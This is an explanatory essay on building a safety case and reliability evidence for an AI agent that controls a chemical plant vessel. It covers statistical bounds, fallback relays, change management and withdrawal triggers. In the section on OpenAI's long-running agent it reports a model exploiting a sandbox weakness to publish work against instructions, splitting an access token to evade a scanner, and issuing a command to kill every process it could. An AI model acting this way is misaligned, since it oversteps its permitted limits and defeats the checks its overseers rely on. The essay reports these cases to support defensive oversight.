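The 840-hour run could not rule out a rate of 31 failures a year for the ENEOS controller, but that bound is not an estimate of how often it actually fails. Short trials often fail to expose poor agents. An agent that overheats the vessel once a year on average, ten times the permitted rate, would have a 91% chance of completing a 35-day trial without overheating it, and a 37% chance of completing a full year.

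The method is infeasible for the rarest failures. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that airliners suffer fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions an hour. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. *CUBICS* (2026), on machine learning in vehicles, also considers it infeasible to demonstrate safety by distance driven alone.

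Even these bounds are optimistic if the hours resemble one another too closely. The 35 days at ENEOS all fell in winter. The vessel's agent makes about 105,000 adjustments a year, but most repeat the same small correction in nearly the same conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence calculated as if every test were independent with a cautious calculation that allows for doubt about independence. As clean tests accumulate, the first approaches certainty, while the second can peak and then fall towards zero, because a very long clean run is also what one would expect if the tests kept repeating each other.

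*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows, with the example of reactor protection software, that this fall in confidence does not happen for a system simple enough to contain no faults. The vessel's relay might be that simple but a language model isn't, so the same clean record can justify more confidence in the relay than in the agent.

*CUBICS* estimates failure probabilities separately for different situations, and the vessel's owner should do the same. If a year's record contains 8,700 hours of steady running and 60 hours of start-ups, the bound for start-ups is as loose as 1 failure in 20 hours. The agent may well be most likely to go wrong during start-ups.

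An owner who already has some evidence can use the Bayesian approach described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. Suppose the owner is 80% confident that the agent would overheat the vessel 0.1 times a year, and thinks that otherwise it would do so once a year. Thirty-five days without overheating would raise this confidence to 81%, a year to 91% and three years to 98%. That is much quicker than 30 years, but only because the calculation starts at 80% and considers only those two rates. The owner needs evidence for the 80%, such as simulator tests and a supervised trial.

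### A safety case for the vessel

Since a 30-year trial is impractical, most of the argument has to rest on the other safeguards. Suppose the agent may cause half of the permitted overheating events, or 0.05 a year. If the fallback fails in 1 takeover in 100, the agent can trigger up to five takeovers a year and stay within its share. To show that it triggers no more than five a year, the owner needs 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 years without a takeover, or about seven months. One takeover in that time would extend the trial to a little over eleven months.

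The owner also needs evidence of the fallback's failure rate, but engineers can test the fallback as often as they like. By the same rule, 300 successful takeovers in a row support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. Engineers can do much of this testing in a few weeks by sending the relay simulated readings, with some full tests on a vessel of hot water. With a fallback, the owner needs seven clean months and 300 successful tests to justify the agent's share, rather than the 60 clean years needed without one.

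A safety case puts such evidence into a structured argument. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) insists that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For the vessel, the main claim could be that it will have at most one accident in 10,000 years, while it makes its usual product under the approved model version, with the listed tools and a working relay. Six narrower claims support it:

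| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent triggers at most 5 takeovers a year | A supervised trial, then seven months without a takeover |
| The fallback fails in at most 1 takeover in 100 | The margin calculation with a measured delay, and 300 successful tests |
| Other causes overheat the vessel at most 0.05 times a year | Failure records for the heater, its controller and similar vessels |
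| The operator misses at most 1 alarm in 10 | 30 successful surprise drills |
| The shutdown system fails at most 1 time in 100 | Its certificate and regular tests |
| One fault almost never defeats several layers | Separate thermometers, accurate wiring drawings, and failed attempts to reach the relay, alarm and shutdown system from the agent's account |

The figures then combine as

(5 × 0.01 + 0.05) × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year.

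*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism, so the result is more cautious than 95% confidence suggests. This is harmless if the owner only wants to know whether the vessel meets its target, but it can mislead an owner comparing two designs assessed by different methods.

No number of clean hours supports the last row of the table, and every row above depends on that row. If the agent could switch off the relay, five takeovers a year would become five overheatings a year, and the accident rate would rise about fiftyfold.

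The owner can base this argument on the methods chemical plants already use to study how a process can depart from its intended state. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through each flow, pressure and temperature and asks what would happen if it were too high, too low or absent. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* explains that Japan revised its guidelines on plant AI partly to clarify how evaluating the AI relates to such studies. The vessel's team could treat the agent's commands like any other flow and ask what happens if a heating target arrives too high, too late, twice or not at all.

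The owner can also collect the evidence at less risk by starting with a lower limit. If the fallback is set to take over at 150 °C but fails, even an operator who needs 10 minutes to respond has time to cut the heat. Takeovers would then expose a bad agent without endangering anyone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises a version of this idea from research on self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". A staged deployment contains the risk early on, and safe operation gradually justifies stronger predictions. However, an agent that saves fuel by working close to its limit may behave differently at 173 °C, so the seven months should be at the final limit.

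### When a change voids the evidence

The safety case assumes that the same agent goes on doing the same job. It is unclear whether this was true at ENEOS. In its 2023 release, Yokogawa cited as a strength that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa later reported that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If the version did change in April, the 840 hours belong to one model and the following year to another, so they can't simply be added together as one model's record.

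A change to the agent can also weaken evidence about the safeguards around it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that as the machine-learning core of a self-driving car evolves, so do the failures its safety subsystem must tolerate. Suppose the engineers ran their 300 takeover tests from the conditions the old agent usually produced. A new version might reach 173 °C in a fuller vessel or while the contents were heating faster. The tests should therefore cover every permitted condition, whichever agent is in use.

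Discarding all earlier evidence would be wasteful if the change is small. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their example, a self-driving car that has operated in a city through the winter continues there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because hazardous situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. In that case, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter can replace about 120 from summer. If the car already has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises the assessor's confidence in the safety target from 84% to 90%, and adding more has little effect.

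If the same proportion held for the vessel, a clean year before a change would save the owner about six weeks of testing afterwards. But the car's software stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Their method needs grounds for believing that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and that is the main thing in doubt with a new language model.

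### OpenAI's long-running agent

A more capable model can be harder to contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when their sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

In one test, the agent had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The agent instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for posting results on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. In another task, a scanner blocked an access token the agent was trying to use. The agent split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

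OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

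A plant could follow the same order of pause, diagnosis, new tests, replay and limited return, but the evidence supporting the return is less thorough than the procedure. OpenAI gives no detection rate for the replays, and notes that a replayed agent does not always repeat what it did before. If "several weeks" means six, that period without a serious circumvention would still be consistent with up to 26 a year, by the rule of three (95% confidence).

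The severity ratings also depend on where the agent was running. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. On a computer that controls a plant, the same command might stop the heating control and the alarm together. Owners who rely on a supplier's incident record should ask what each action would have done at their own plant.

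### Using the plant's own change procedures

Chemical plants already have a procedure called management of change. Before anyone alters equipment, a recipe or a control program, somebody describes the change, engineers assess its hazards, and a named person approves it. Replacing a part with an identical one usually needs no review. A model update is not an identical replacement, though a supplier may present it as routine maintenance, because nobody can show that the new version behaves the same as the old one.

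For the vessel, the review would go through the safety case and decide which evidence the owner has to collect again:

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Fallback tests, if they covered every permitted condition; alarm drills; shutdown tests | Access tests, supervised trial and seven months without a takeover |
| New tool that can reduce cooling | Alarm drills and shutdown tests | All of the above, plus the margin calculation and fallback tests |
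| New operating mode, such as cleaning | Access tests | Safe state, limits, fallback tests and a separate count of takeovers |

Changes to the agent's instructions need the same review, as do changes the supplier makes on its own servers. The owner may not notice the supplier's changes unless the contract fixes the model version. Staff at ENEOS were working on another model and said they could go straight back to the current one if the other failed. An agent's owner could not do that if the supplier had withdrawn the old language model.

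If the supplier replaces its model every four months, no version will complete a seven-month trial. The owner can either keep one version for years or improve the fallback. If the fallback failed in only 1 takeover in 1,000, the agent could trigger up to 50 takeovers a year, and 22 days without one would be enough to support that rate. The engineers would need 3,000 successful tests of the fallback instead of 300, but they would run them only once, and each new agent would then need only the shorter trial.

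A permit to work covers hazardous jobs outside the routine, such as sending a person into a vessel to clean it. The permit states the job, its time limit, the equipment to isolate and who must confirm that everyone is out. If an agent can turn on the heat, the permit should list the agent among the hazards to isolate, and somebody should lock the relay in the position that blocks the agent's commands.

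The owner could use the same form to give the agent temporary extra access. If engineers want it to analyse and adjust alarm settings during a maintenance week, a permit can name the settings, when access ends and who will check the settings before production resumes. The agent should not be able to issue, extend or close a permit.

### When to withdraw authority

The owner should write the triggers for withdrawal before the agent starts, because after a profitable year people will find reasons to excuse it. For the vessel they might be:

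| Trigger | Example | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Breached limit | The agent tries to write to a forbidden setting, or the vessel passes 180 °C | The fallback takes over and the agent loses all write access |
| Frequent takeovers | Three in a month | The agent goes back to giving advice |
| Drift | The measured temperature moves further from the simulated one with each batch | The owner lowers the limit and has the thermometers and jacket checked |
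| Failed monitor | The relay misses three signals in a row | The relay blocks the agent's commands |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A new raw material, or readings outside the tested range | The ordinary controller takes over |
| Unapproved change | The model version differs from the one in the safety case | The agent is disconnected until the review is complete |

The threshold for takeovers is based on the agent's allowance of five a year. An agent that averages five a year, at random times, will trigger two or more in about 7% of months and three or more in about 1%. Two takeovers in a month therefore justify an investigation, and three are good grounds for withdrawing authority. An agent that averages one takeover a week would reach three within the first month about 81% of the time.

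The trigger for unfamiliar conditions has a precedent in another project in the Liaison Council's summary. ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks planned to let an AI system control a plant directly, and the project required the AI to indicate when the plant had left the range covered by its training. On the vessel, a separate program should check for this, because an agent that misunderstands a situation may also fail to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar.

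Counting takeovers properly requires detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad found that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. An entry of "four monitor errors" could mean four needless takeovers, each of which ruined a batch, or four missed ones, any of which could have caused an accident. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a takeover was needed, because the fallback changed what happened next. Engineers have to reconstruct from the log what the agent would have done, and the result depends on the accuracy of their simulation.

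Withdrawing authority should take less evidence than granting it, because stopping the agent needlessly loses some fuel savings, while waiting for proof may lose the vessel. Restoring authority should be slow. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, when reactor protection software fails a test, engineers typically take it offline, fix it and resume testing with a new sequence of demands. If the vessel's owner repairs the agent after a failure, the seven months likewise start again. This makes it tempting to dismiss an awkward takeover as a faulty reading, so somebody who doesn't benefit from the fuel savings should classify each takeover.

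Withdrawing the agent is also possible only if the plant can run without it. ENEOS staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal operation, but normal operation meant adjusting those two valves by hand every 15 minutes. Yokogawa says one benefit of the AI is that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators to do this around the clock. After more than four years, some of the operators on shift may never have adjusted the valves by hand.

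### The cost of waiting

This caution does harm if the agent would have controlled the vessel better than the operators do. People get tired, forget steps and misread displays, and they stay in charge while the agent is being tested. Yokogawa claims that its controller improved safety at the Yokkaichi plant by preventing human error. According to the Liaison Council's summary, fires and leaks at hazardous facilities in Japan had not become less frequent, and experienced operators were retiring. The Council expects AI control to reduce trouble caused by operating mistakes.

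That is plausible, but neither source counts operator errors before and after. The measured benefit at ENEOS is lower steam use, and a controller can save steam without making accidents less likely. Accidents also tend to start during upsets, when the controller's advantage is least certain. *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (Koul, 2022) reports that Yokogawa manager Hiroaki Kanokogi told an online press conference that the AI could control the process almost perfectly in stable conditions, but that people remained very important when something unexpected disturbed it. If operators take over whenever conditions become difficult, the AI runs the plant only in easier conditions, and a comparison of accident rates will make it look safer than it is.

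The owner can estimate how confident they should be that an agent is good before skipping its trial. Suppose operators heating the vessel by hand overheat it 0.05 times a year, while a good agent would do so 0.01 times a year and a bad one once a year. A good agent would therefore prevent 0.04 overheatings a year, and a bad one would add 0.95. The expected gains and losses balance when the chance that the agent is bad is about 4%, so the owner should skip the trial only if more than 96% confident that the agent is good.

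The answer changes if the alternative to the agent is worse. If the experienced operators have left and their replacements overheat the vessel 0.5 times a year, the break-even point is near a 50% chance that the agent is good, so an agent that is more likely good than bad would be an improvement. The argument against waiting is therefore strongest where a plant cannot find qualified people, though such a plant will also struggle to supervise the agent or take over from it.

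Both calculations leave out the relay and the fallback, which would protect the vessel against a careless operator as well as a careless agent. If they fail 1 time in 100, they cut the experienced operators' rate of 0.05 overheatings a year to 0.0005. A good agent without them would cut the rate only to 0.01. An owner whose main concern is safety should therefore fit the fallback now, and can then test the agent for as long as it takes to gather enough evidence.
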